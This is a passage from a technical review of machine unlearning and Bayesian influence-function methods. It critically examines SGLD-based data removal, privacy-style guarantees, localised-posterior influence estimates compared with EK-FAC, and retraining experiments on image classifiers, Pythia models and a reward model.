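These plots mainly show whether the posterior is in the right position, which a shift can correct. If the clusters were well separated and started with 500 points each, the two reduced clusters would have 100 points each, and the posterior variance of their centres should grow about fivefold. A shift leaves the variance unchanged, so even a perfectly positioned posterior would have an ε of about 1.6.

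The harder test used a small convolutional network and CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten equal classes. Fu, He and Tao sampled the network's parameters with SGLD and removed images from a single class, 64 at a time. They removed 3,000 random images from the class in one experiment and all 5,000 in the other. Their baseline runs the sampler for another 1,000 steps on the remaining data after each removal. They call this importance sampling, although it doesn't reweight draws as importance sampling normally does.

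They also ran a membership-inference attack that classifies an image as training data if the network's confidence in the correct label is above a threshold. The attack accuracy in the table is the share of removed images classified as training data.

| Images removed | Method | Error on removed images | Attack accuracy | Estimated ε, in thousands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | No removal | 18.9% | 80.1% | 4,079.5 |
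| 3,000 | Further sampling | 28.7% | 72.3% | 4,228.1 |
| 3,000 | Shift | 31.1% | 69.2% | 4,070.6 |
| 3,000 | Retraining | 46.7% | 51.9% | 0 |
| 5,000 | No removal | 19.1% | 80.6% | 4,173.2 |
| 5,000 | Further sampling | 54.1% | 46.5% | 4,342.0 |
| 5,000 | Shift | 74.0% | 26.6% | 4,151.3 |
| 5,000 | Retraining | 100% | 0% | 0 |

The shift closes 44% of the gap in error between the original network and the retrained one when 3,000 images are removed, and 68% when the whole class is removed. It beats further sampling in both cases, although that baseline may have been at a disadvantage. The step size had fallen to under 1% of its initial value by the end of training, and 1,000 more steps of that size would not move the network far.

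The attack adds little independent evidence. In every row, its accuracy and the error on the removed images sum to between 98% and 101%, so the attack is nearly equivalent to checking whether the network classifies the image correctly.

Fu and colleagues (2021) report times for Fashion-MNIST, a set of 60,000 small pictures of clothing. With SGLD, training took 39.4 seconds and removal took 4.0 seconds. With variational inference, they took 338 and 5.0 seconds. If the removal time is for one batch of 64, clearing a class of 6,000 images with SGLD would take over six minutes, about ten times as long as retraining. The method would then save time only when just a few removal requests arrive at once.

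### Why the estimated divergence hardly falls

By Fu, He and Tao's definition, the removal on CIFAR-10 achieved almost nothing. The estimated ε fell by 0.2% when they removed 3,000 images and by 0.5% when they removed 5,000. On Fashion-MNIST, the shift closed over 90% of the gap in error, but ε still fell by less than 1%.

Much of this is due to the estimator, which uses 100 draws from each distribution in a space of roughly a million dimensions. For each processed draw, it divides the distance to nearby retrained draws by the distance to nearby processed draws. It then averages the logarithm of this ratio and multiplies by the number of parameters. An ε of 4.08 million therefore means that the retrained draws are typically about 60 times further away than the neighbouring processed draws. A shift doesn't change the distances among processed draws, so a 0.2% fall in ε means that the shift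 brought them about 1% closer to the retrained ones.

Separate training runs tend to end at different parameters even on the same data, so much of the four million may be unrelated to the deleted images. Fu, He and Tao try to limit this by starting the runs from the same pretrained network. They then average the divergence over several such starting points, which gives an upper bound on the divergence between the full distributions. The zero for retraining in the table comes from comparing the retrained distribution with itself. Comparing two independent retraining runs would be more informative, because it would show how low a successful removal could bring the estimate.

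The theorem gives little reassurance at these sizes. Before multiplying by an unknown constant, K⁴/N³ is 0.65 for 3,000 removed images, 5 for 5,000, and 51 for the mixture experiment. Removing data in small batches makes this term tiny for each batch, but the theorem assumes draws from the exact posterior, and after the first batch the draws are only shifted copies of earlier draws.

Even under ideal conditions, ε would be large for a network. Suppose a million parameters have a Gaussian posterior, and removing 6% of the data lowers every parameter's precision by 6%. The best shift would then leave an ε of about 940, because the tiny mismatches in each parameter's spread add up.

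The deleted images also came from one class, which makes the effect of deleting them harder to predict by adding up their separate influences. In *How to sketch a learning algorithm*, Gunn (2026) criticises adding influences for such closely related examples. Gunn's alternative stores higher-order derivatives of the whole training process in random directions and uses them to predict what the model would output if it had been trained without a given subset of the data. It leaves the deployed model unchanged. The prediction error can be made arbitrarily small if these derivatives shrink fast enough as their order increases, a condition Gunn has checked only in minimal experiments with a tiny language model.

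### Similar behaviour and similar distributions

Error rates and attacks measure the network's behavior, and here they show progress that ε does not capture. Fu, He and Tao also compared the confidences that the processed and retrained networks assign to each class. On the removed images, the total difference per image, which can be at most 2, fell from 0.50 to 0.35 when they deleted 3,000 images and from 1.42 to 0.67 when they deleted 5,000. A divergence over parameters also counts differences that don't affect predictions, such as a different order of the hidden units.

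But the expected behaviour doesn't always mean that the data's influence is gone. A high error on the deleted class could mean that the network has forgotten those images, or that the algorithm has damaged whatever the network uses to recognise the class. Someone with access to the parameters can also look for traces of the deleted data that don't affect the predicted label.

*Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) offers evidence of such a mismatch for other removal methods. It uses cosines to compare the direction in which each method changes a model with the direction in which retraining changes it, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. For the seven methods, the cosines are between 0.70 and 0.93 on the deleted data but between −0.34 and 0.40 on the retained data. A held-out retrained model scores 0.96 and 0.54, so even retraining is not fully reproducible on the retained data. Still, three of the methods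 have cosines of about −0.3 there, which means their changes point slightly away from those of retraining, and tests on the deleted data alone would not reveal this.

### Objections to dividing out the data

With an exact posterior, removing data should produce the posterior from the remaining data. Montcho and colleagues show that this is the only distribution that minimises a natural measure of information loss. *Machine Unlearning for Gibbs Supervised Learning Algorithms* (2026) proves that one can obtain this posterior using only the deleted data, by treating the current posterior as a prior and fitting the deleted data with a suitable scaling.

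*Challenges and Pitfalls of Bayesian Unlearning* examines deletion from an approximate posterior. The deleted datum's likelihood was a factor of the exact posterior, but it may not be a factor of the approximation. If it isn't, dividing by it is like deleting a datum that was never included. For example, deleting a reading of 20 from the four measurements, none of which is 20, gives a posterior mean of −1.5, lower than any of the measurements.

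As in the Poisson example, the result may not be a distribution. In one of the paper's examples, the prior is proportional to exp(−θ⁴ + 1.5θ²) and two data contribute the factors exp(−(θ+1)²) and exp(−(θ−1)²). At θ = 0, the prior contributes a curvature of −3 to the total loss and each datum contributes 2, so a Gaussian fitted at the peak has precision 1. Removing either datum leaves a precision of −1, and the resulting function grows without limit. The exact posterior after removal would still be well defined because of the θ⁴ term.

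The paper also tests removal on a small network that has learned a sine wave from 300 noisy points. It deletes the 200 points in the middle, leaving 50 on each side, and tries two methods. One fits a Gaussian at the posterior's peak, and the other is the variational method of Nguyen, Low and Jaillet. Both depend heavily on a setting that balances forgetting against staying close to the old posterior. When this setting is very low, the posterior after removal gives the deleted points almost no probability. In one variational run, the predictions also moved away from some of the points that had not been deleted.

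A model retrained without the deleted data may still predict them well from similar data, so removal should not aim to make the model predict them badly. The paper also raises the concerns that errors build up when removal is repeated, and that deletion becomes harder if someone has tuned the prior or other settings on the full dataset. Dividing out one person's likelihood does not undo that person's effect on those settings.

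The shift method never changes the spread, so it avoids negative precisions, but it can also accumulate errors. *Error Accumulation in Second-Order Sequential Machine Unlearning* (2026) studies related methods that update a point estimate with second derivatives and add noise. It constructs a model in which repeated deletions violate the promised guarantee by a wide margin, even though the noise follows the prescribed rule.

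### Continuing to sample on the remaining data

Chien and colleagues avoid division by keeping the remaining data and continuing to sample. They train with noisy gradient descent on the average loss f = L/N:

θₜ₊₁ = Π[ θₜ − η ∇f(θₜ) + noise ]

The noise has variance 2ησ² in each parameter, and Π moves any point outside a ball of radius R to the ball's surface. Apart from this projection, the update is SGLD with the full dataset in every batch. Setting σ² = 1/N targets the ordinary posterior, and a larger σ targets a flatter version.

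Deleting a record means replacing it with another and running the same update k more times. The process has a unique long-run distribution for each dataset, so these extra steps move the parameters from the old distribution towards the new one. The target is the algorithm's own long-run distribution at its finite step size, so the bias that usually makes SGLD an imperfect posterior sampler does not weaken the guarantee.

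Deletion is faster than retraining because the old distribution is already close to the new one. For strongly convex losses, the divergence starts at order 1/N² or less for one record and shrinks exponentially with k. Retraining from an arbitrary start typically begins with a divergence that doesn't shrink as N grows.

Chien and colleagues tested this on logistic regression. Deleting one record took one further step and gave about the same accuracy as retraining for 10,000 steps. Deleting 100 records at once took up to about 2,500 steps, depending on the noise. More noise makes deletion faster but the model less accurate. The experiments that removed 100 records in smaller groups used σ = 0.03. For the 11,982 MNIST digits, this gives a noise variance about 11 times that of the ordinary posterior.

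### How the privacy guarantee differs from a KL bound

Chien and colleagues measure closeness with the Rényi divergence of order α > 1:

D_α(p‖q) = log E_q[(p/q)^α] / (α − 1)

As α approaches 1, this becomes the KL divergence. Larger values of α give more weight to places where p is much denser than q. Their guarantee bounds the divergence in both directions, for every dataset and every possible replacement of a record. It implies a form familiar from differential privacy, the standard theory of privacy guarantees. For any set A of parameter values,

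P(processed in A) ≤ e^ε · P(retrained in A) + δ

and the same holds with the two distributions swapped. Here ε limits how much the odds can change, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions.

A KL bound limits an average, so it can still allow rare but conclusive evidence. Suppose the processed distribution gives a region probability 0.001 and the retrained one gives it only 10⁻³⁰. The KL divergence could be just 0.06, but anyone who saw a draw from that region would be practically certain that the deletion was incomplete. The privacy guarantee with ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵ rules out this case.

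The four-number example shows why the direction matters. After the best shift, the KL divergence is only 0.012. But the processed variance is 0.2 and the retrained variance is 0.25, so the retrained density is many times higher far from the mean. The Rényi divergence from the retrained to the processed posterior is infinite for all α ≥ 5.

The ε that Fu, He and Tao report is also an estimate for particular deletions, and their theorem contains unknown constants. For logistic regression, Chien and colleagues can compute their ε before any deletion request arrives, so a company could state it by then.

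### Fitting the noise to the record

A guarantee that covers every possible record must add enough noise for the most influential one. Benarroch, Atif and Cappé (2026), in *Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds*, fit the noise to the record that someone wants deleted. If training has no noise, they keep a running total for each datum:

total ← c · total + η ‖∇ℓ_i(θₜ)‖

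where c ≤ 1 is the factor by which each training step shrinks the distance between two runs. The total is an upper bound on how far the datum has moved the parameters. When a request arrives, they take k noisy gradient steps on the remaining data, with noise proportional to this total. Outliers have large gradients, so they need more noise.

They tested a version for noisy training on a linear model that predicts depth from features of indoor photographs, with 38,400 training patches. The typical patch needed one-eleventh of the noise that a uniform guarantee would require. At ε = 0.1, the prediction error after deletion was between 0.8 and 3.0 metres for most of the patches they examined, compared with 5.4 metres for Langevin unlearning. These errors are still large for a room, so a strict guarantee makes even this simple model inaccurate.

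Benarroch and colleagues also tested deletion by a Newton step, a close relative of the classical influence function. For this model, the step is exact if training has fully converged. But after 1,000 training steps its guaranteed ε was about 4,000, which guarantees almost nothing because a factor of e^4000 allows almost any change in the odds. The Newton step became competitive only after about 5,000 training steps, while their own method gave an ε between 1 and 10 throughout.

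Their guarantee instead compares the processed model with one trained without the record and then put through the same noisy steps. This works even when training is deterministic and retraining gives a single point rather than a distribution. The guarantee covers one deletion request and doesn't extend directly to a sequence. Chien and colleagues cover sequences, but their bound accumulates error with each request, and their method needs more steps than an older one when deleting only five records at a time.

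Neural networks remain the hardest case. Chien and colleagues prove that their guarantee also holds for smooth non-convex losses, but the bound is far too loose to use because it depends on a constant containing the factor exp(4(R + ηM)²/(2ησ²)), where M is the largest allowed gradient. With R = 1 and 2ησ² = 0.01, this factor is at least e^400, and the number of steps the guarantee requires grows with it. *SoK* (2026), a survey of unlearning, describes newer methods that avoid restrictive smoothness assumptions by combining noisy fine-tuning with modified gradients. For example, *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (2025) clips large values and adds noise during fine-tuning. Benarroch and colleagues say that the main obstacle to guarantees fitted to individual records in deep networks is bounding how much one record affects each step of non-linear training.

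## Influence in a posterior centred on a trained network

Ranking training examples by their influence on a network's prediction requires less accuracy than guaranteeing a deletion, and a rough estimate may be enough. The covariance formula can produce this ranking from posterior draws, but nobody can draw from the full posterior of a large network. The loss has a huge number of separate low regions, and a Markov chain that starts in one will not reach most of the others in any realistic time. When φ is a loss, the chain can miss copies of a network that differ only by swapped hidden units, because every copy gives the same losses. But other regions contain networks that make different predictions, and the chain would have to visit those regions in the right proportions.

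The theory of SGLD doesn't help much. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) points out that the usual convergence proofs assume a limit on how fast the gradient of the loss can grow, and shows that even deep linear networks, which multiply their input by several matrices in a row, violate this assumption. The squared error of such a network with k layers is a polynomial of degree 2k in the parameters, so with two or more layers its gradient grows faster than linearly. Earlier work had shown that a Langevin sampler with a fixed step size can diverge on such a loss.

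Someone investigating a deployed network also wants to know about that particular network, so an average over every network consistent with the data would be the wrong answer even if it could be computed.

### Replacing the prior with a Gaussian

Kreer and colleagues therefore sample only near the trained parameters θ*. They replace the prior with a Gaussian centred on θ*, with precision γ in every direction:

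p_γ(θ) ∝ exp( −Σ_i ℓ_i(θ) − (γ/2) ‖θ − θ*‖² )

This is the localised posterior, which Lau and colleagues had already used to measure how flat the loss is around a trained network. The influence of datum i on φ under this distribution is again −Cov(φ, ℓ_i). θ* doesn't have to minimise the loss, so one can also compute this influence for a half-trained network.

If θ* does minimise the summed losses, it is also the peak of the localised posterior, because the gradient of the added term is zero there. The curvature at the peak is H + γI. Approximating the localised posterior by a Gaussian with covariance (H + γI)⁻¹, and keeping only the linear parts of φ and ℓ_i, gives

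−Cov_γ(φ, ℓ_i) ≈ −∇φᵀ (H + γI)⁻¹ ∇ℓ_i

This is the classical influence function with damping γ. Damping, the usual fix for a Hessian that has no inverse, can therefore be interpreted as a Bayesian prior that the parameters lie close to θ*.

The Gaussian that localises the posterior is centred on parameters fitted to the same data, including the datum whose influence we want. Suppose the measurements are 1, 2, 3 and 8, with unit noise variance and a flat prior, so the fitted value is their mean, 3.5. Giving the Gaussian precision γ = 4 produces a localised posterior with mean 3.5 and precision 8, and the influence of the datum 8 on the mean is 4.5/8 = 0.56. Without localisation it would be 1.125. Deleting the 8 exactly, while leaving the Gaussian where it is, moves the mean only to 2.86, although the remaining measurements average 2. The localised posterior therefore gives something like the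 constrained response described by Bae and colleagues, in which the network has to stay near its present parameters. It cannot be used to certify that a record's influence has been removed. The shrinkage matters less for ranking data, and with a single parameter it leaves the ranking unchanged because it scales every influence by the same factor.

### Running the sampler

The estimator has four steps:

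1. Start several SGLD chains at θ*.
2. At each step of each chain, run the network on all the training examples and queries of interest and record their losses.
3. Draw a separate random batch of m training data and update the parameters.
4. At the end, pool the draws from all the chains and compute the covariance between each training loss and each query loss.

The update in step 3 is

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − (ε/2) [ (Nβ/m) Σ ∇ℓ_k(θₜ) + γ(θₜ − θ*) ] + noise

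where the noise has variance ε in each parameter. The factor β, called the inverse temperature, multiplies every loss. Kreer and colleagues introduce it because training a network for a fixed number of steps does not obviously correspond to a posterior given N data. They tune the product Nβ as one setting, which acts as the number of data that the sampler treats as evidence. Tempering also multiplies every influence by β, but this doesn't change their order.

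For figures and examples, Kreer and colleagues divide each covariance by the two standard deviations to get a correlation. This stops a few examples with highly variable losses from dominating, but it also hides the size of each example's influence. In the earlier version of the four-number example, with a Gaussian prior, the data 1 and 8 have influences of −0.36 and 1.04 on the posterior mean, but the correlations of their losses with θ are almost equal in size, at 0.985 and −0.998.

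A language model's loss on a text is the sum of its losses on the individual tokens, so the same method works token by token. The influence of one training token on one query token is the negative covariance of their losses. Giving a token weight zero removes its loss from the training objective, but the model still uses the token as context for predicting later ones. One forward pass produces the losses for all the tokens in a text, so computing the influences for all token pairs requires no more passes than computing them for all text pairs.

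### Time and memory

Kreer and colleagues compared the time and memory needed for sampling and for EK-FAC, the layer-by-layer approximation of curvature, on the Pythia suite of open language models. They estimated the influence of 400 training texts on 18 queries, using 2,000 draws. For the largest models, with up to 2.8 billion parameters, sampling was about 100 times faster and used the same amount of GPU memory. They did not check either method's estimates against retraining in this test because it would have taken too much computation.

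The test conditions favoured the sampler. At each draw, it ran the network on 418 texts, for a total of about 836,000 forward passes. EK-FAC needed only 18 × 400 = 7,200 comparisons between queries and training texts, but Kreer and colleagues first fitted its curvature factors to a million examples. An analyst needs to fit these factors only once per model and can then reuse them. Kreer and colleagues also used a memory-saving option that moves part of the work to the CPU, which probably slowed EK-FAC further. Once the factors are fitted, each further query adds 400 comparisons for EK-FAC and 2,000 forward passes for the sampler.

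On ResNet-9, a small image classifier, EK-FAC was about five times faster than sampling. Kreer and colleagues attribute this to the small size of the network, which makes the fit quick. But according to their own formulas for running time, sampling should have been faster. They put the sampler's time in proportion to the number of draws times the combined number of training examples and queries, which is 23 million for the full experiment. They put EK-FAC's scoring time in proportion to the number of training examples times the number of queries, which is 475 million. The second formula assumes the software recomputes every training gradient for every query, but the measured times suggest that it doesn't have to.

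The sampler must keep in memory one number per draw for every example, or a running covariance matrix if there are more draws than examples. EK-FAC's factors for the 2.8-billion-parameter model took 41 GiB of disk space. Hoogland, one of the method's authors, writes in *Jesse Hoogland's Shortform* that the method scales better with model size but worse with dataset size. Kreer and colleagues list limits of about 50 million tokens of data and about 3 billion model parameters in the slides for their 2026 conference talk.

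### Predicting retrained image classifiers

Kreer and colleagues tested accuracy with the linear datamodelling score, which Park and colleagues introduced. The score is the rank correlation between summed influences and the results of retraining on random subsets, normally computed for each query separately and then averaged over queries. Because it uses only ranks, it does not detect errors in the overall size of the estimates. It also tests sums over many data, so it gives little evidence about whether the estimated influence of any one datum is right.

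The experiment used a ResNet-9 with about 2 million parameters, trained for eight epochs on 47,500 images from CIFAR-10. Influences were estimated from four chains of 100 draws each. For the test, the network was retrained for one epoch on each of 100 random subsets, with all 10,000 test images as queries. The number of candidate images varied, as did the share of candidates in each subset, from 10% to 70%. The whole pipeline was repeated with five random seeds.

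The localised estimates scored about the same as EK-FAC. They were slightly worse with large candidate sets, by less than the margin of error, and slightly better with small ones. Both methods consistently beat TRAK, which compares randomly projected gradients, and gradient similarity, which is the inner product ∇φᵀ∇ℓ_i with no Hessian. TRAK normally averages over several trained networks but used only one here, so its score may understate its usual performance.

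Based on this experiment, Kreer and colleagues call their results state of the art in their abstract. But EK-FAC is a weak baseline for this architecture. ASTRA, which refines EK-FAC's estimate recursively, scored more than twice as high as EK-FAC on ResNet-9. Kreer and colleagues discuss ASTRA but left it out of their comparison.

The scores also varied a lot between seeds, rising and falling together across methods. Kreer and colleagues suggest that the score may be an unreliable measure, or that influence functions in general may not capture what happens when a network is trained without particular images. Randomness in training probably contributed too, since they retrained only once on each subset, whereas the ASTRA experiments retrained several times.

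### A worse result on a language model

*Bayesian Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution*, a 2025 workshop paper by Kreer, Wu and colleagues, reported initial results comparable to EK-FAC on both language and vision models. The retraining test in the full paper did not support this for language models. For that test, Kreer and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-14M, the smallest model in the Pythia suite, on 4,096 passages of English Wikipedia, each 1,024 tokens long. They retrained it on each of 100 random halves of these passages and used another 256 passages as queries.

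| Method | Linear datamodelling score |
|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.221 |
| Gradient similarity | 0.198 |
| Localised posterior | 0.110 |

Kreer and colleagues searched widely over the sampler's settings, and 0.110 was the best score they found, so an analyst who couldn't check against retraining would probably do worse. Gradient similarity, which ignores curvature and has nothing to tune, scored almost twice as high.

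The paper's printed formula for the score ranks the queries within each subset, whereas the usual definition ranks the subsets for each query. Ranking queries would reward a method for predicting which passages are hard, regardless of the model's training data. If the experiments had used the printed formula, the scores should have varied little between subsets, because the same passages would be hard for every subset. The reported standard deviations are 0.11 to 0.13, close to the 0.10 that chance alone produces in a rank correlation over 100 subsets. This suggests that the experiments used the usual definition.

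### How tightly the Gaussian holds the parameters

The sampler's settings help to explain these results. Write H̄ for the Hessian of the average loss, H/N. With tempering, the curvature of the localised posterior at its peak is NβH̄ + γI, and the leading term becomes

−(1/Nβ) ∇φᵀ (H̄ + (γ/Nβ) I)⁻¹ ∇ℓ_i

The ratio γ/(Nβ) therefore acts as damping on the average loss. Kreer and colleagues published the settings in the first two numeric columns of this table, and the other two columns are calculated from them. The last column gives the standard deviation of a parameter in a perfectly flat direction.

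| Experiment | γ | Nβ | γ/(Nβ) | 1/√γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v1, similar images | 1,000 | 10 | 100 | 0.032 |
| Pythia-2.8B, token pairs | 7,000 | 2,000 | 3.5 | 0.012 |
| Pythia suite, speed test | 300 | 30 | 10 | 0.058 |
| ResNet-9, retraining | 10,000 | 200 | 50 | 0.010 |
| Pythia-14M, retraining | 50,000 | 800 | 62.5 | 0.0045 |

In a direction where the average loss has curvature μ, the inverse in the leading term is 1/(μ + γ/(Nβ)). If μ is far below γ/(Nβ), this is approximately Nβ/γ, regardless of the exact value of μ. Together, all such directions contribute approximately −∇φᵀ∇ℓ_i/γ, with the gradients restricted to those directions. This is gradient similarity up to a constant factor.

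Most directions in a large network seem to be of this kind at a ratio of 50 or more. Klochkov and Liu's measurements for ResNet-18 imply that the eigenvalues of its curvature matrix add up to about 13,500. None of them is negative, so fewer than 300 of the network's 11 million directions can have a curvature above 50. By the same calculation, fewer than 200 of the 1.3 billion directions in their OPT language model can have a curvature above 62.5. Kreer and colleagues retrained different networks, but much the same is probably true of those.

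In the two retraining experiments, the leading term is probably gradient similarity with the few steepest directions down-weighted. This could explain the advantage over gradient similarity on ResNet-9. The flat directions receive almost none of the extra weight an inverse Hessian would give them. At a ratio of 50, a direction with curvature 0.1 contributes 0.2% of what it would without damping. In the ASTRA experiments, such directions carried much of the information that predicts retraining.

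Gradient similarity itself did better on Pythia-14M, so the shortfall there needs a further explanation, and noise is a strong candidate. In both retraining experiments, the Gaussian's pull shrinks a displacement in a flat direction by only 5% per step, so successive draws are very similar. With plain SGLD, the products in the covariance would then have a correlation of about 0.9 from one draw to the next, and 1,200 draws would be equivalent to about 60 independent ones. Estimating the inner product of two gradients from 60 random displacements leaves an error of about 13% of the product of their lengths, whereas computing the two gradients directly gives the inner product exactly. Kreer and colleagues kept the number of draws fixed when they searched over settings, so they did not test whether more draws would help. They also let only the attention weights vary, which may have left out part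 of the effect.

One result doesn't fit this account neatly. On ResNet-9, Kreer and colleagues tried ratios from 1/3 to 1,000, and after a burn-in of 100 steps the scores were stable wherever the loss had settled. But at a ratio of 1,000 the leading term should be almost pure gradient similarity, which scored lower in the main comparison. They say the sampler works better when it adapts the step size to each parameter, and the chains may have been too short for the effect of those step sizes to fade. The leading term may also miss something important.

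### Similar images, similar words and disagreements in sign

Kreer and colleagues also compared the two methods on Inception-v1, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. For a photograph of a terrier, the most influential training images under both methods were of other terriers. In three of their four examples, the same training image ranked first under both methods.

The localised estimates and EK-FAC sometimes disagreed about the sign of an influence. For a photograph of a lemon, the localised estimates implied that training on oranges helps, while EK-FAC implied that it hurts. Kreer and colleagues suggest that both may be right at different levels of detail, because training on oranges teaches the network about fruit in general, which helps with lemons, but also teaches it to prefer the label "orange" over "lemon".

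Damping alone could produce such a reversal. Suppose the lemon's loss has gradient (3, 1) and the orange's has gradient (3, −1). The first direction represents fruit in general and has curvature 100. The second separates the two fruits and has curvature 0.1. With damping of 100, as in this experiment, the orange's influence on the lemon's loss is

−(9/200 − 1/100.1) = −0.035

so the orange helps. With damping of 0.001 it is

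−(9/100.001 − 1/0.101) = 9.8

and the orange hurts. Strong damping lets the steep, shared direction decide the sign. It would also explain why the sampler found few images with a strongly harmful influence, while EK-FAC's most harmful and most helpful images often had scores of similar size. Kreer and colleagues propose varying the settings to test their idea, and the same experiment would test this one.

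In the token-level version on Pythia-2.8B, losses rose and fell together for words with related meanings, such as "She" and the French "elle", "3" and "three", and "objectives" and "goals". The draws came from the weakest damping in the table, a ratio of 3.5. The correlations show that the model's handling of such words depends on shared parameters. This is a plausible sign of influence, but nobody retrained the model without one word to measure the effect on the other.

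When Kreer and colleagues measured influence on a whole answer instead of single tokens, neither method gave interpretable results. The answer was an AI assistant's description of its objective function. The texts that the sampler ranked highest mostly shared common tokens with it, such as "to", "my" and the full stop. The methods ranked only 400 training texts, so there may have been no better matches among them. EK-FAC sometimes gave different results when rerun with the same settings, and the sampler was more consistent.

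### How accurate the draws are

The covariance formula is exact, so any error beyond the first-order extrapolation must come from the draws or from the choice of γ and β. Hitchcock and Hoogland tested samplers on deep linear networks, for which the local learning coefficient, a measure of the posterior's shape, is known. The coefficient is λ if the parameters near a minimum whose loss is within δ of the lowest value fill a volume proportional to δ^λ. It is half the number of parameters if the loss curves upwards in every direction and smaller if some directions are flat. λ can be estimated from the average loss of a sampler's draws.

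They ran five samplers on networks with up to about 100 million parameters. Each sampler had some step size at which its error was close to zero on average, but many plain SGLD runs diverged at that setting. The two versions that adapt the step size to each parameter were accurate over a wider range and better at ranking networks correctly. One of them, RMSProp-SGLD, also failed conspicuously when the steps were too large, while plain SGLD could return a plausible wrong number. The errors depended on how flat the minimum was. In smaller networks, SGLD's estimates were too low at the flattest minima but accurate at less flat ones, where the adaptive versions' estimates were too high.

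The benchmark task is harder than the one Kreer and colleagues gave their sampler. Its γ is 1 and its Nβ is about 72,000, so the damping ratio is about 0.00001, and each chain runs for 50,000 steps. At a ratio of 50, most of the localised posterior is close to a round Gaussian, which is easy to sample but contains little information from the data. The benchmark also checks an average loss, and a sampler could estimate that accurately but still give a poor estimate of the covariance between the losses on two individual examples.

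In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) faced the same dilemma with Pythia-1B. They sampled the parameters of one component at a time, such as a single attention head, and measured how the model's predictions changed on a bracket-matching task. With the usual weak localisation, SGLD moved each weight by several times its typical size and altered the predictions. When localisation was strong enough to preserve the predictions, the draws depended only on the prior.

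Some published settings may fall on the wrong side of this line. With plain SGLD, the chains in Kreer and colleagues' speed test would move a weight in a flat direction by about 0.04. The chains that disturbed Pythia-1B would move it by 0.05 to 0.06, but they varied one component at a time, whereas the speed test varied the attention and MLP weights together. The chains in the Pythia-14M retraining test would move a weight by less than 0.005. The hundredfold speed advantage and the accuracy score therefore come from very different kinds of draw.

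Ji and colleagues also measured how far the loss departs from a quadratic. They displaced a component's weights at random by about 2.5% of their typical size, which nearly always preserved the predictions. The average rise in loss, measured as the KL divergence from the original predictions, matched the quadratic approximation to within 0.04% in the median case. The average loss therefore has hardly any effects beyond the Hessian at this distance from the trained network, although including such effects is one of the attractions of the localised posterior's covariances. These effects were large for some components at displacements of 40%, but the chains for the MLP layers no longer preserved the predictions at that distance. The loss on an individual example may depart further from a quadratic than this average does.

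### Whether better samplers will close the gap

Kreer and colleagues attribute the low score on Pythia-14M to immature SGLD sampling rather than to the method itself. Nobody yet understands well how temperature, localisation and step size interact in language models. Kreer and colleagues expect better samplers and a principled choice of these settings to close the gap with EK-FAC.

Even perfect draws at the same γ and β would leave out most of the information in the flat directions, although a better sampler would reduce the noise. Including that information requires lowering γ relative to Nβ, which brings back the hard sampling problem in Hitchcock and Hoogland's benchmark. Because γ and β also define the distribution being sampled, convergence diagnostics can't show which γ is right. Choosing γ requires an outside standard such as retraining, which usually takes too much compute for a large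 model.

Later work has mostly made the sampling more careful. *Patterning* (2026) used a tiny step size and 5,000 draws per chain in a small bracket-matching model, because the chains tended to become unstable at larger step sizes. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) describes running independent chains and calculating a standard error from the differences between them. Adding this to any influence estimate would take little extra work and would show when the noise is as large as the estimates.

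Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, ran a different kind of retraining test on a reward model with 9 billion parameters. The model scores a chatbot's responses and tends to favour long or heavily formatted ones. They measured this bias with a benchmark that pairs correct and incorrect responses. The correct response is longer or more formatted in Easy pairs, the incorrect response is in Hard pairs, and the styles match in Normal pairs. They used draws from a localised posterior to estimate how each of 74,508 training pairs influences the average loss on each group. They then solved for weights on the training pairs that should, to first order, raise the loss on Easy pairs and lower it on Hard pairs, and retrained the model with those weights using five random seeds.

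| Benchmark pairs | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 87.6% | 73.6% |
| Normal | 70.6% | 69.1% |
| Hard | 42.4% | 56.6% |

The model changed in the intended direction, so the covariances contained information about what retraining would do. Reweighting the pairs by length alone worked much worse, so this information was not only about length. The weights computed on this model also reduced the bias in versions with 2 billion and 27 billion parameters.

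Accuracy on the Hard pairs rose from 30% to 66% for chat questions but did not change for programming. On Easy pairs where the model should prefer an answer to a refusal, accuracy fell by 44 percentage points. Wang, Donoway and Murfet traced most of this drop to a small class of training pairs in which the rejected response is a short refusal, and confirmed this with another retraining experiment.

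The experiment is, however, a limited test of the estimates' accuracy. Its target and reweighting strength were chosen by trying several and looking at the benchmark results. The changes in weight were also large, with a standard deviation of 0.56, and about 5% of the weights were negative. For those, the preferred and rejected responses were swapped, which the first-order formula does not prescribe. The experiment also did not include weights from EK-FAC or gradient similarity for comparison. Gradient similarity would be the most informative comparison, because on Pythia-14M it predicted retraining better than the sampler did.

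## Whether training a network samples from a posterior

Training again with a new random seed gives a different network, so a dataset and a training procedure together define a distribution over networks. The argument for using a posterior covariance to predict the results of retraining is that this distribution resembles a posterior, so the retrained networks should respond much as the posterior does when a datum's weight changes. But resemblance is not enough, because two distributions can agree on the full data and still respond differently when one datum changes.

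### Retraining as a draw from a distribution

A seed fixes the initial parameters and the order of the training data. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) treats each run as one draw from a distribution over trained networks. Distributional attribution is the task of predicting how that distribution, or the resulting distribution of some φ, would change if certain data were left out of training.

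They measure the change in φ by its average, its variance and the Wasserstein distance. To estimate the Wasserstein distance from two equally long lists of values, one sorts both lists, pairs them in order and takes the root mean square difference. Unlike the KL divergence, the Wasserstein distance is in the same units as φ.

For Gaussians, the squared distance is the squared change in the mean plus the squared change in the standard deviation. Suppose deleting one datum shifts the mean of φ by 0.3, while deleting another shifts it by 0.1 and raises the standard deviation from 1 to 1.5. The distances are 0.3 and 0.51, so the second datum matters more by this measure, even though it shifts the mean less. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found such a reversal in a small regression task, where deleting one example hardly moved the average prediction but made the networks' predictions differ much more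 from one another.

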